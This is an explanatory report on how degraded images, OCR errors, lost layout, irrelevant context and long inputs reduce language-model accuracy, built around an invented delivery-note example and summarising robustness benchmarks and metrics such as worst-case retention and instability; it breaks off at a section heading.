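# How noisy inputs degrade language-model reasoning

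## What makes an input noisy, and how a model takes it in

A large language model is a program that answers a question or instruction by continuing the text piece by piece. Its accuracy depends in part on how the task is presented. A clean input gives the task as correct digital text with nothing irrelevant around it, while a noisy input gives the same task with a degraded image, transcription errors, lost layout or irrelevant material. Noisy inputs are common in office work, where they include photographed forms, poor scans and tables at the bottom of a week's correspondence. Models that solve the clean version of a task often fail on the noisy one. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tested 18 systems on 812 images of documents, charts and tables, and found that systems that are more accurate on clean images are not necessarily more robust to damaged ones.

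This report will return to the following invented example. A warehouse clerk photographs a delivery note of 20 lines. Each line has an item, a four-digit amount in euros and, if the item arrived, a handwritten tick. The clerk pastes the photograph below a 6,000-word email thread and asks an assistant how many items are missing and what they cost. Four lines have no tick. Their amounts are 1240, 2385, 1175 and 3160, so the right answer is four items and 7,960 euros. Neither figure appears on the page, so the model has to find every line without a tick, count those lines and add up their amounts.

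### Tokens, attention and the context window

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token in English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so the clerk's thread is roughly 8,000 tokens long. The split depends on spelling, capitals and even spaces, so "red" and "Red" can be different tokens. One wrong letter in a transcript may therefore change which tokens the model receives.

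The model generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token joins the input for the next. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built this procedure into the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The context window is everything the model can take into account when it produces its next token, including instructions, documents, earlier turns of the conversation and its own reasoning so far. In *Context windows*, a page for developers who use its Claude models, Anthropic likens the window to a working memory, separate from the text on which the model trained. Recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5, have room for a million tokens, and the clerk's whole message would fill about one per cent of that. But Anthropic warns on the same page that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, which it calls "context rot".

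Attention is the operation that moves information between token positions. For the position at work, the network computes a vector, the query. Every position that it may draw on has two more vectors, a key and a value. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length, gives that position a score *s*. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into weights:

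weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)]

The output is the average of the values under these weights. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always sum to one, so an additional token takes some weight from the others, which is one possible reason irrelevant text spoils an answer. An attention head is a unit that does this computation with its own query, key and value vectors. Vaswani and colleagues gave each layer of their network eight heads, so that different heads could draw on different positions at once.

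In some models, the attention weights on the actual tokens sum to less than one. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-OSS, a pair of models that OpenAI released for anyone to download, does this by adding a learned term to the denominator when computing the weights. A head can then give almost no weight to any token.

Many current models also write intermediate text, called reasoning tokens or the chain of thought, before the final answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a model may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, and they occupy the context window even when the user cannot see them. For the delivery note, they might include a copy of all 20 lines. If the model copies an amount wrongly, the wrong amount becomes part of the input for every later step.

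How long this text stays in the context depends on the product. OpenAI says its reasoning models discard reasoning tokens between the steps of a conversation, though its example is GPT-5.5, which predates GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic keeps them by default from Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards. So even if the clerk types the same words into two products, the models may read a follow-up question about the delivery note in different contexts.

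### Two routes from paper to tokens

The photograph can enter the context window by either of two routes. The older one is optical character recognition (OCR), which converts an image of text into digital text. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also includes in OCR the tasks of extracting tables, formulas and charts, and restoring the reading order where a page has columns or broken paragraphs. The paper distinguishes three types of system. A pipeline first detects the layout and then sends each region to a specialised recogniser. An end-to-end model converts a page image into finished text in one step. A general vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, can transcribe the page on request.

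Whichever system transcribes the page, the language model that answers the question receives ordinary text tokens, an average of 1,034 per page in the 8,561 pages that Zhang and colleagues collected. It has no access to the original page, so if the OCR system dropped a tick mark, no later step can recover it from the transcript.

On the other route, a vision-language model receives the image itself. Its vision encoder divides the image into small squares, called patches, and turns them into vectors. These vectors are visual tokens, which the language model processes alongside the text tokens. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a patch in Claude models measures 28 × 28 pixels, so an image becomes ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉ visual tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. OpenAI uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels in GPT-6 Astra and most of its other recent models. With the open-weight Gemma 4,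 the user instead picks one of five sizes between 64 and 1,089 tokens, and every image gets that number whatever its dimensions (Alonso and Lapata, 2026, *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens*).

These details matter because the system shrinks any image over a model's limit before the model processes it. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, or 1075 × 1520 pixels. The page would need 2,145 visual tokens, but Claude models before version 4.7 allow only 1,568, so the system reduces it to 924 × 1307 pixels. Each patch then covers a square of paper a little over 6 millimetres wide, enough for a whole handwritten tick or about three printed digits, so a four-digit amount in ordinary type spreads over at least two patches. Later Claude models have a limit of 4,784 tokens and process the same page at full size.

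OpenAI's models also resize images differently depending on the setting. GPT-6 Astra keeps the original dimensions of most images by default, but its "high" setting reduces a 2048 × 2048 pixel image to 1600 × 1600, although the clerk sees the same photograph on the screen in every case.

Vision encoders outside these products vary even more. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) compares eleven of them on the images of eight document benchmarks and reports averages from 196 to 4,096 visual tokens per image. The two encoders with the lowest average, one of them the widely used CLIP, shrink every image to 224 × 224 pixels. A digit 2.5 millimetres high on an A4 page would then be about two pixels high, and a model could not tell a 3 from an 8 however long it reasoned. Alonso and Lapata saw a milder form of this when they shrank table images for seven models, including Qwen 3.5-9B and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Once the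 cell values became illegible, accuracy dropped and the models reasoned for longer.

In the standard arrangement for documents of several pages, the encoder processes each page separately and the system joins the resulting sequences end to end. *DocSEAM* (2026) describes this arrangement in order to change it. If the delivery note ran to a second page without column headings, the visual tokens for that page would contain no information about the headings on the first, and the language model would have to connect the columns to their headings itself.

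A model can also receive a document by both routes at once. Anthropic's *PDF support* explains that when a user sends Claude a PDF, the system converts each page into an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it. The context then contains two versions of every amount, which may differ.

### Five kinds of noise

The first kind is a degraded image, one with blur, shadow, a tilted page, heavy compression, or too few pixels. Anthropic and OpenAI both list rotated pages among the known weaknesses of their current models and advise users to make sure that text in images is large enough to read.

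Transcription errors are wrong, missing or extra characters in digital text. Zhang and colleagues call them semantic noise because they change what the text means. If an OCR system turns 3160 into 8160, the wrong amount still looks plausible, and nothing in the transcript marks it as doubtful.

OCR can lose a page's layout even when it gets every character right. In a table, a tick means "this item arrived" only because it is on that item's line. If the OCR system outputs the items, then the amounts, then sixteen ticks in a row, the text no longer shows which items arrived. Of the 8,498 questions that Zhang and colleagues wrote for their benchmark, 2,364 depend on tables and another 691 on the correct reading order, together more than a third. They also study what they call formatting noise, which consists of surplus commands for bold or italic type, stray white space, and tables that appear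 in different markup languages. Unlike the loss of layout, this noise leaves the content intact, though it may still hinder a model.

Irrelevant text is material in the context that does not help answer the question. Each piece is called a distractor. Users add some of this text, as the clerk did, and software adds more. A modern assistant's prompt often includes passages from a search, the output of other programs and leftovers from earlier steps.

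Length should be treated separately from distractors because a long input may not contain any. A 2,000-line delivery note in which every line is relevant would still be harder for a model than a 20-line one.

One kind of noise often produces another. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* notes that damaged images can lead to both OCR errors and distorted structure. To produce realistic transcription errors, Zhang and colleagues distorted page images in eight ways, including watermarks and background stains, and ran three OCR systems on the results.

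If the clerk's message goes through OCR, it has all five kinds of noise at once. The photograph is slightly blurred, the transcript has a wrong digit, the ticks are no longer matched to their lines, and the note comes after 8,000 tokens of unrelated email. Suppose the assistant replies that five items are missing. The blur may have hidden a tick, or the OCR system may have put two ticks on one line. The model may also have had all 20 lines right and miscounted, or taken the number from an email about an earlier delivery that arrived five items short. The reply reads the same in all these cases, and a remedy for one does nothing for the others.

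### Five classes of context

Researchers who study irrelevant text need a finer division, because a sentence about canteen hours and a false statement about the delivery are unlikely to do the same harm. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) sort context into five classes, which they regard as standard. Their examples all accompany the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", which should end with Berlin. The last column applies the classes to the invented email thread.

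| Class | What the text does | Example for the capital of Germany | Counterpart for the delivery note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | Contains the right answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | "Four items are missing, worth 7,960 euros." |
| Counterfactual | Asserts a wrong answer to the same question | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | "Two items are missing from this delivery." |
| Related | Gives the same sort of fact about something else | "The capital of France is Paris." | "Last month's delivery was six items short." |
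| Irrelevant | Makes sense, but shares no subject or topic with the question | "Computers are useful." | "The canteen closes at three on Friday." |
| Random | Has no connected meaning | "Calculator." | A stray fragment of a tracking code |

The scheme suits questions whose answer is a word that the context can contain. It fits the clerk's question less well, because the thread has no golden sentence and the evidence is spread over 20 lines. The five classes also don't cover every sentence, although Kukreja and colleagues present them as a partition of any context. For example, "Germany has nine neighbours" does not name a capital, so it is neither golden nor counterfactual. It is about Germany, so it is neither related nor irrelevant in their sense, and it is not random.

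*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) treats any text that does not entail the answer as irrelevant. It divides such text into an easy kind, on a different topic from the question, and a hard kind, on the same topic and sometimes about the same people or things. Under this scheme, "The capital of France is Paris" is irrelevant to any question whose answer it does not entail. Two papers on "irrelevant context" can therefore have tested different material. Distractors written to resemble the question or its evidence are called hard negatives. Email threads contain natural versions of them, since colleagues tend to write about one delivery after another.

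### Where the answer can go wrong

Between the paper and the reply, the clerk's question can fail at seven points.

1. The photograph or the resizing destroys detail. A faint tick vanishes and the count rises to five, or 3160 looks like 8160 and the cost rises to 12,960 euros.
2. The transcript is wrong. If the whole column of ticks slips down a line, the count may stay at four while the cost belongs to other items.
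3. The model has the right 20 lines and reasons badly, for example by adding the four amounts incorrectly. A wrong total looks the same whether the fault lies in reading or in arithmetic, which is why researchers give a model the same content once as text and once as an image and compare its accuracy; the difference is the modality gap.
4. Something in the thread changes the answer, such as last month's six missing items.
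5. Inside the network, attention heads carry content from the emails to the position where the model produces its answer, and support for the right number weakens.
6. The thread does its damage through length. The model finds the note, but after 8,000 tokens of email its reasoning is less thorough than it would have been on the note alone.
7. The model loses count. It skips a line or includes one twice, and a single slip in 20 lines is enough to make the answer wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI both caution that their models may give only approximate counts of the objects in an image.

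## How to measure what noise costs

To find out whether noise causes wrong replies, a tester gives the model the same questions in clean and noisy form and compares the results.

### The paired test

For the clerk's task, the test could use 200 delivery notes with known answers, each in two versions. Both versions must come from the same notes because some notes are harder than others. If the clean set had the short notes and the noisy set the long ones, the gap between the scores would partly reflect length. In terms of variance, where A and B are the scores on the two versions of a question,

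variance(A − B) = variance(A) + variance(B) − 2 × covariance(A, B)

When the same questions are hard in both versions, the covariance is large, and subtracting it removes much of the random variation from the comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the formula to two models that answer the same questions, but it also holds for one model and two versions of its input. In Wang's example, two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. An unpaired comparison then needs a gap of 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

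The noisy version should differ from the clean one in only one way. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* applies five kinds of image damage separately, each at three severities, so each model has 15 noisy scores to compare with one clean score. Testing several severities shows whether accuracy declines gradually or collapses. It also reveals faults in the test, since a score that rises as the damage gets worse is probably due to chance. In a pilot with 18 kinds of damage, coarse pixelation reduced accuracy the most, but the benchmark leaves it out because it made characters unrecognisable and the task effectively unsolvable.

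Two kinds of noise together can cause a larger or smaller loss than the sum of their separate losses. In a small trial with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, pixelation and simulated snow together lowered the score by 12.7 points, almost twice the sum of their separate effects. Other pairs lowered it by less than the sum. So a tester who has measured each kind of noise alone still has to test the combination that users send.

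The noisy version must also still contain the evidence needed to answer the question. In *What the Window Does Not Contain*, Alam (2026) audited 470 questions about venture-financing documents, each paired with an excerpt, and found 17 whose excerpt lacked this evidence. A test of noise would wrongly attribute failures on such questions to noise, when no model could have answered them from the input. Across twelve model configurations, answers to these 17 questions varied between identical runs in 34% of cases, against 9% for questions that passed the audit. But when Alam moved the excerpt for ten of the 17 to include the evidence, the answers did not become reliably more stable, so the missing evidence may not have caused the variation.

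Identical runs can differ because the model assigns a probability to each possible next token and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. One answer per question is therefore weak evidence. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared successive versions of two older model families, Llama 3 with 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with 3, on 2,000 questions with ten answers each. Using a single answer built from the most probable tokens missed 42% of the questions where the success rate had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those where it had not.

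A model can give different answers to the same input even when it always takes the most probable token. *Preference Is Not Intervention* (2026) reports that 1,000 conditions with Qwen3.5-9B were accidentally run twice under this setting, and only 96% of the answers agreed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends collecting repeated answers and advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variation. Wang points out that lowering the temperature also changes the average score.

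Even with repeated answers, chance alone can make the success rates on clean and noisy inputs differ. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in both versions, and answers each version 20 times. The two success rates will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. To find this noise floor, the tester draws two groups of answers from the clean runs alone, treats one group as if it were noisy and computes the same measure. Any difference between the groups is due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of null test, with two samples from one model. It calculates margins of error by resampling whole questions rather than individual wordings, since several wordings of one question are not independent evidence.

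A non-significant difference does not prove that noise is harmless, because a small test can miss a real effect. To support that claim, the tester must set a margin for the difference in advance and show that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) did this for Jev, a hosted model that returns a probability for each of several options. Adding up to 128 unrelated questions to the same call changed the average probability by less than 0.0006, far inside the preregistered margin of 0.02. This may reflect how the service separates questions more than the model's resistance to distractors, but it shows that additional material need not change an answer.

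### Average and worst-case retention

Retention is accuracy on noisy inputs divided by accuracy on their clean versions. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* defines an average form of it, Relative Corruption Retention (RCR), a worst-case form (WCR) and an index that combines both with clean accuracy (CRI):

RCR = average over all noisy conditions of min(noisy accuracy / clean accuracy, 1)

WCR = lowest noisy accuracy / clean accuracy

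CRI = ∛(clean accuracy × RCR × WCR)

Suppose a model gets 80% of the delivery notes right when they are clean, and 76%, 64% and 48% at three levels of blur. Dividing each blurred accuracy by the clean accuracy gives ratios of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. RCR is their mean, 0.783, and WCR is the lowest, 0.60. CRI is the cube root of clean accuracy × RCR × WCR, or 0.80 × 0.783 × 0.60, which gives 0.722.

The minimum in the first formula keeps a gain under one condition from offsetting a loss under another. With it, a model unaffected by noise will still tend to score slightly below 1, because only the chance losses count. WCR has a similar bias, since the lowest of 15 scores is low partly by chance. Some of the paper's confidence intervals for RCR extend above 1, up to 1.028, which is impossible with capped ratios, so their calculation apparently left out the cap.

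CRI can fall when a model improves on clean inputs. If no ratio exceeds 1, the product under the root equals the average noisy accuracy times the lowest noisy accuracy, divided by clean accuracy. Suppose the model above improves from 80 to 90% on clean notes and keeps its three noisy scores. Its CRI falls from 0.722 to 0.694, although it does no worse on any input. A buyer who only wants the most right answers on blurred notes should compare the noisy accuracies. Retention is useful for finding out how much of its ability a model keeps under noise.

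### Changes that cancel out

All three measures are calculated from accuracy over a whole set of questions, so they miss changes that cancel out within the set. Suppose a tester puts the clerk's email thread before each of four questions, and the model's chance of answering each one correctly changes as follows.

| Question | Chance alone | Chance with the thread | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
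| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Average accuracy is 75% in both columns, and retention is exactly 1. Yet the model now fails the first question more often than it solves it. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, propose two measures that detect this. For each question *i*, let Δᵢ be the average chance of success over all the irrelevant contexts in the test, minus the chance without any context. With *N* questions,

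instability (INS) = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

worst-tail degradation (WTD) = −(average of Δᵢ over the K% of questions with the lowest Δᵢ)

In the table, the changes sum to zero, but their absolute values sum to 1.0, so instability is 0.25. With K set at 25%, the worst tail contains only the first question, so WTD is 0.5. A model can have high instability because context mostly helps it, whereas a high WTD always means that some questions got much worse.

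INS can miss the effect of noise on a question because Δᵢ is an average over contexts. If one email thread makes a question easier and another makes it harder by the same amount, the question counts as unchanged.

### Ten thousand tokens of pseudo-words

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang wanted a context with no information that could help or mislead a model. They generated 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, removed any English words, and used the rest to build ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. Each context came before the question, as a separate message. The 1,690 questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions), and SimpleQA Verified (questions with short factual answers). Eight models answered every question 20 times without a context and twice with each of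 the ten contexts. The models used no reasoning tokens or, if a model didn't allow that, its lowest reasoning setting.

For each model, the table shows the value furthest from zero on any of the four benchmarks, in percentage points, so the figures in a row may come from different benchmarks. WTD covers the worst tenth of questions. The last two columns already exclude the noise floor.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
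|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | −1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that ran without reasoning. The experiment did not cover the newer GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model. The contrast between average and tail is clearest for GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy fell by 2.1 points on average and by 26.2 points on the worst tenth of questions. Accuracy on most questions hardly changed, and the most improved and most degraded tenths together account for 88% of the total absolute change.

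Some averages changed more than the paper's title suggests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell by 5.9 points on SimpleQA. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has the highest instability in the table, 13.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, but its average there rose by 8.5 points, so much of this instability was a net gain visible in an ordinary accuracy score.

Chance alone can produce a worst-tail loss. Before correction, GPT-5.5 had a worst-tail loss of 20.6 points on MMLU-Pro, and the clean runs alone produced 10.6. This floor is high because the measure selects the questions with the worst results and then reports those same results, including any bad luck. As a second check, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang picked the worst tenth of questions using half of the runs and measured the loss on them with the other half. This gave a larger loss than subtracting the floor did in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. For Mistral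 Large 3 on GPQA-Diamond, it gave 61.7 points instead of 53.2, though with a wide interval of 40 to 75. The values in the table are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Two of the paper's examples show how small the affected steps can be. In one, GPT-5.4 had to compute 22 / 2 + 9. Without context it first wrote 19 but ended on the right option, 20, while with the pseudo-words it settled on 19. The other question asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry. Without context the model picked Z, which is not a vowel, and with the pseudo-words it correctly picked E. In a sample that GPT-5.5 classified, wrong calculations, including miscounts, made up 62% of the new errors on MMLU-Pro, while wrong facts made up 96% on SimpleQA. The clerk's task depends on counting and adding, so it is closer to the MMLU-Pro questions.

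The affected questions differed from model to model. The correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Noisy measurements can hide a correlation, so Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also compared each model with itself, using separate halves of its runs. These correlations averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, high enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would have shown up as at least 0.22. The lack of a shared pattern on MMLU-Pro is therefore real, and testing one model won't identify the questions that will go wrong in another.

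But the correlation reflects the direction of the changes as well as their size, so two models could be unsure about the same questions and still change in opposite directions. Alam found some evidence of shared weaknesses in the financing documents, where no context was added. When a question was among the five on which one model's answers varied most, it was also among another model's ten most variable 19% of the time, about nine times the rate expected by chance. The ten models compared included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which both have newer successors. In the pseudo-word experiment, a model's uncertainty on the clean question modestly predicted how much its success rate would change, with a correlation of 0.21, but barely predicted whether it would rise or fall.

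### What changes the size of the effect

Pseudo-words are an artificial kind of noise, so Zhang, Koyejo and Yang repeated the test on GPT-5.4 with random tokens, web pages, and 20 earlier exchanges in which the model answered other questions from the same benchmark. All three caused instability. The earlier exchanges caused the most on both benchmarks tested, MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, possibly because they look most like the task. Which questions were affected depended partly on the type of context, with an average correlation between types of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

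Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to have a measurable effect. With GPT-5.4, the worst-tail loss kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while with GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Length also changed which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the per-question changes at 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those at 10,000. A tester who finds the fragile questions using a short email above the delivery note therefore learns little about which questions are fragile below a long thread.

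Both instability and worst-tail loss dropped sharply when GPT-5.4 went from no reasoning to low effort. GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning mode, improved when the prompt asked it to think step by step. On MMLU-Pro, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail loss from 19.7 to 6.4. The table above therefore overstates the instability and loss that users of a reasoning model should expect. Raising the effort from medium to high did not further reduce worst-tail loss for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4's calculation errors largely disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

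Training also affects stability, and a more accurate model can be less stable. For models that run locally, the experiment used the probability of the right option directly, so it needed no repeated answers. With 1,000-token contexts, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant raised instability from 3.7 to 6.3 points in Qwen3.5-9B and from 6.7 to 8.4 points in Google's Gemma 4 12B. Gemma's worst-tail loss also rose from 24.5 to 40.7, even though its accuracy without context improved from 58.5% to 78.5%.

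### When an average is enough

Average accuracy is enough when only the total number of errors matters and all errors are equally bad. For example, a wholesaler can estimate how many of next month's 10,000 delivery notes will need correction from accuracy on noisy inputs alone, if the test notes resemble the real ones. The same measure is enough to choose between two scanners or two OCR systems if staff check the results anyway.

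The clerk, by contrast, needs the reply about this delivery note to be right if it leads directly to a claim against the supplier, even if the email thread made some other delivery note easier. Per-question reliability also matters when later steps depend on an answer, or when a company changes a system whose results people already rely on. Cacioli found that the step from Llama 3 to 3.1 raised average accuracy by only 1.6 points, but among the questions that were not already at floor or ceiling, 34% improved and 28% got worse.

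In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency over repeated runs as the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the success rate on one task. Suppose one assistant always gets three delivery notes right and always fails on a fourth, while another has a 75% chance of getting each note right. Both are 75% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0.25. The first is easier to manage if the note it fails on has a recognisable feature, such as handwriting, because a clerk can check notes with that feature.

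Measuring reliability on a single question takes many answers. If a model gets the question right half the time, and you collect 20 answers to a clean version and 20 to a noisy one, the success rate must change by about 31 percentage points to be statistically significant. Halving that threshold takes four times as many answers. When nobody knows the right answer yet, as with a new delivery note, the clerk can still ask several times and see whether the replies agree. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

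## What photographs and scans do to reading

Two photographs of the same delivery note can look equally poor but cause different mistakes. Some damage erases the detail that distinguishes one character from another. Other damage leaves every character legible but shifts its position, so that a tick no longer lines up with its item or the software reads the lines in the wrong order.

### What each kind of damage destroys

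Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Suppose the strokes of a printed digit are two pixels wide, and the camera moves sideways during the exposure so that every point smears over seven pixels. An upright stroke then keeps about two-sevenths of its contrast. Grey fills the gaps on the left side of a 3, which are most of what distinguishes it from an 8. Low resolution does similar harm because a single pixel averages an area that held both ink and paper. Software cannot reverse either loss with certainty.

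JPEG compression saves space by storing fine detail in each 8 × 8 block of pixels less precisely. Strong compression leaves ripples beside the strokes of characters and may remove a mark as small as a decimal point. A shadow darkens both paper and ink, which reduces the difference in brightness between them. Printed digits usually remain legible, but a faint pencil tick may be lost in the image noise.

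Tilting a page leaves its strokes intact but puts marks from the same line at different heights in the image. Suppose the lines of the note are 6 millimetres apart and the ticks are 180 millimetres to the right of the item names. A tilt of 2 degrees shifts each tick by 180 × tan 2°, or 6.3 millimetres, which is slightly more than one line. Software that groups marks by height would then assign every tick to a neighbouring item. When the camera is not square to the page, perspective makes the shift vary from place to place, so rotating the image cannot correct it.

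Page curl bends lines of text, so a rectangle drawn around one line also takes in part of the next. *DocPTBench* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes many failures of specialised document readers on photographs to such rectangles. A reader that divides the page into the wrong regions may recognise each word but still put the words in the wrong order.

### Eighteen kinds of artificial damage

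The pilot for *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* measured how much some of these losses reduce accuracy. It tested six vision-language models, among them GPT-5.2 and several open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100 questions about text in images. To compare different kinds of damage fairly, the researchers adjusted each one to produce four set levels of difference from the original image on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. The table gives the share of clean-image accuracy that the models lost, averaged over models and levels.

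| Damage | What the software did | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | Merged pixels into larger blocks | 46.1% |
| Glass blur | Displaced pixels at random, then blurred them | 44.5% |
| Elastic deformation | Bent the image smoothly | 31.0% |
| Motion blur | Smeared it in one direction | 29.2% |
| Defocus blur | Put it out of focus | 26.9% |
| Zoom blur | Smeared it outwards from the centre | 23.7% |
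| Colour shift | Moved the red, green and blue layers apart | 23.0% |
| Snow | Laid semi-transparent flakes over it | 21.7% |
| Slight rotation | Turned it by a few degrees | 14.2% |
| Impulse noise | Made random pixels black or white | 14.0% |
| Gaussian noise | Varied every pixel at random | 11.9% |
| Glare | Added bright patches | 11.6% |
| Shot noise | Imitated the grain of a dim photograph | 9.1% |
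| Brightness | Darkened the image | 5.8% |
| Moiré | Added a wave pattern, as from a screen | 4.7% |
| Contrast | Reduced the contrast | 4.4% |
| Fog | Added a whitish haze | 4.0% |
| Frost | Added a crystal pattern | 2.0% |

The images had changed by equal amounts on LPIPS, yet the losses differ more than twentyfold. The most damaging kinds of distortion disturb the edges of strokes, while darkening the page or reducing its contrast mostly leaves them in place. So a dark, low-contrast photograph of the delivery note may be safer than a bright one that is slightly blurred.

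This order does not always hold, however. Figures from the paper's later trial of combined damage imply that glass blur and elastic deformation, each applied alone at medium strength, did not lower GPT-5.1's score on documents. Pixelation lowered it by 2.7 percentage points, snow by 3.9 and colour shift by 4.6. Image size may be part of the reason, because the later trial set the strength of glass blur in pixels, and a displacement of two or three pixels that ruins small print barely affects a large heading. GPT-5.1 was also not among the six pilot models, most of which were much smaller.

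### Documents against charts and tables

The full benchmark, OCR-Robust, keeps five of the 18 kinds: glass blur, motion blur, elastic deformation, colour shift and snow. Its 812 questions fall into two sets, one of 482 on documents, receipts, street and shop text, handwriting, screenshots and typeset mathematics, and one of 330 on charts, geometry diagrams and tables. The next table gives clean accuracy and worst-case retention for ten of the 18 systems. Worst-case retention is the share of clean accuracy left under the most harmful of the 15 conditions.

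| System | Documents, clean | Documents, worst-case retention | Charts and tables, clean | Charts and tables, worst-case retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.7% | 0.920 | 71.5% | 0.860 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 0.799 | 71.8% | 0.717 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.6% | 0.882 | 49.7% | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7% | 0.875 | 78.2% | 0.624 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 54.2% | 0.770 | 49.4% | 0.632 |
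| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 72.8% | 0.826 | 57.3% | 0.640 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 62.9% | 0.794 | 61.5% | 0.650 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.8% | 0.838 | 55.5% | 0.738 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 67.8% | 0.867 | 59.7% | 0.711 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, then GPT-5.1 | 52.9% | 0.753 | 26.4% | 0.805 |

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* reports an average worst-case retention across all 18 systems of 0.826 on the first set and 0.676 on the second. (The values in its results table average 0.685 for the second set, which barely changes the comparison.) Average retention over all 15 conditions differs much less, at 0.94 and 0.91. Charts and tables are thus only slightly more fragile on average, but some conditions severely reduce performance on them.

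Colour shift was one of the main causes. At the highest strength, several models lost more than 40% of their clean accuracy on charts, diagrams and tables. The software had moved the colour layers apart by at most five pixels, which gives every thin line a coloured fringe. The paper attributes the loss to structured images' dependence on fine visual cues. A reader can guess a blurred word from the rest of the sentence, but nothing around a thin line in a chart shows which legend entry it belongs to. The delivery note, a table, has the same weakness, because nothing else in a row shows whether its item arrived.

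The last system in the table answers from a transcript instead of the image. Its worst-case retention on charts and tables is high, but its clean accuracy was only 26.4%, which left little room for a drop. GPT-5.1 scored nearly twice as high on the same clean images when it received them directly. The transcript may have left out much of what the charts and diagrams showed, but the test included only one OCR system, and another might have done better.

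All these scores come from prompts that asked for only the answer, so a model without reasoning tokens has to read the numbers and calculate with them in one step. Letting three open models reason first raised clean accuracy by 17 to 30 points on documents and by 5 to 27 on charts and tables. Worst-case retention rose for all three on documents. On charts and tables it rose for two and fell for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, from 0.632 to 0.594, although that model's accuracy under the worst condition still rose from about 31% to 45%.

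The benchmark probably understates how much photographs and scans impair reading itself. In a check for leaked answers, GPT-5.4 got about 17% of the questions right without any image, often because the question already contained the necessary numbers. Blur can have little effect on answers that don't depend on the image. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash also have successors, so the values in the table do not describe the models that a company would choose today.

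### Photographed pages, and the same pages flattened

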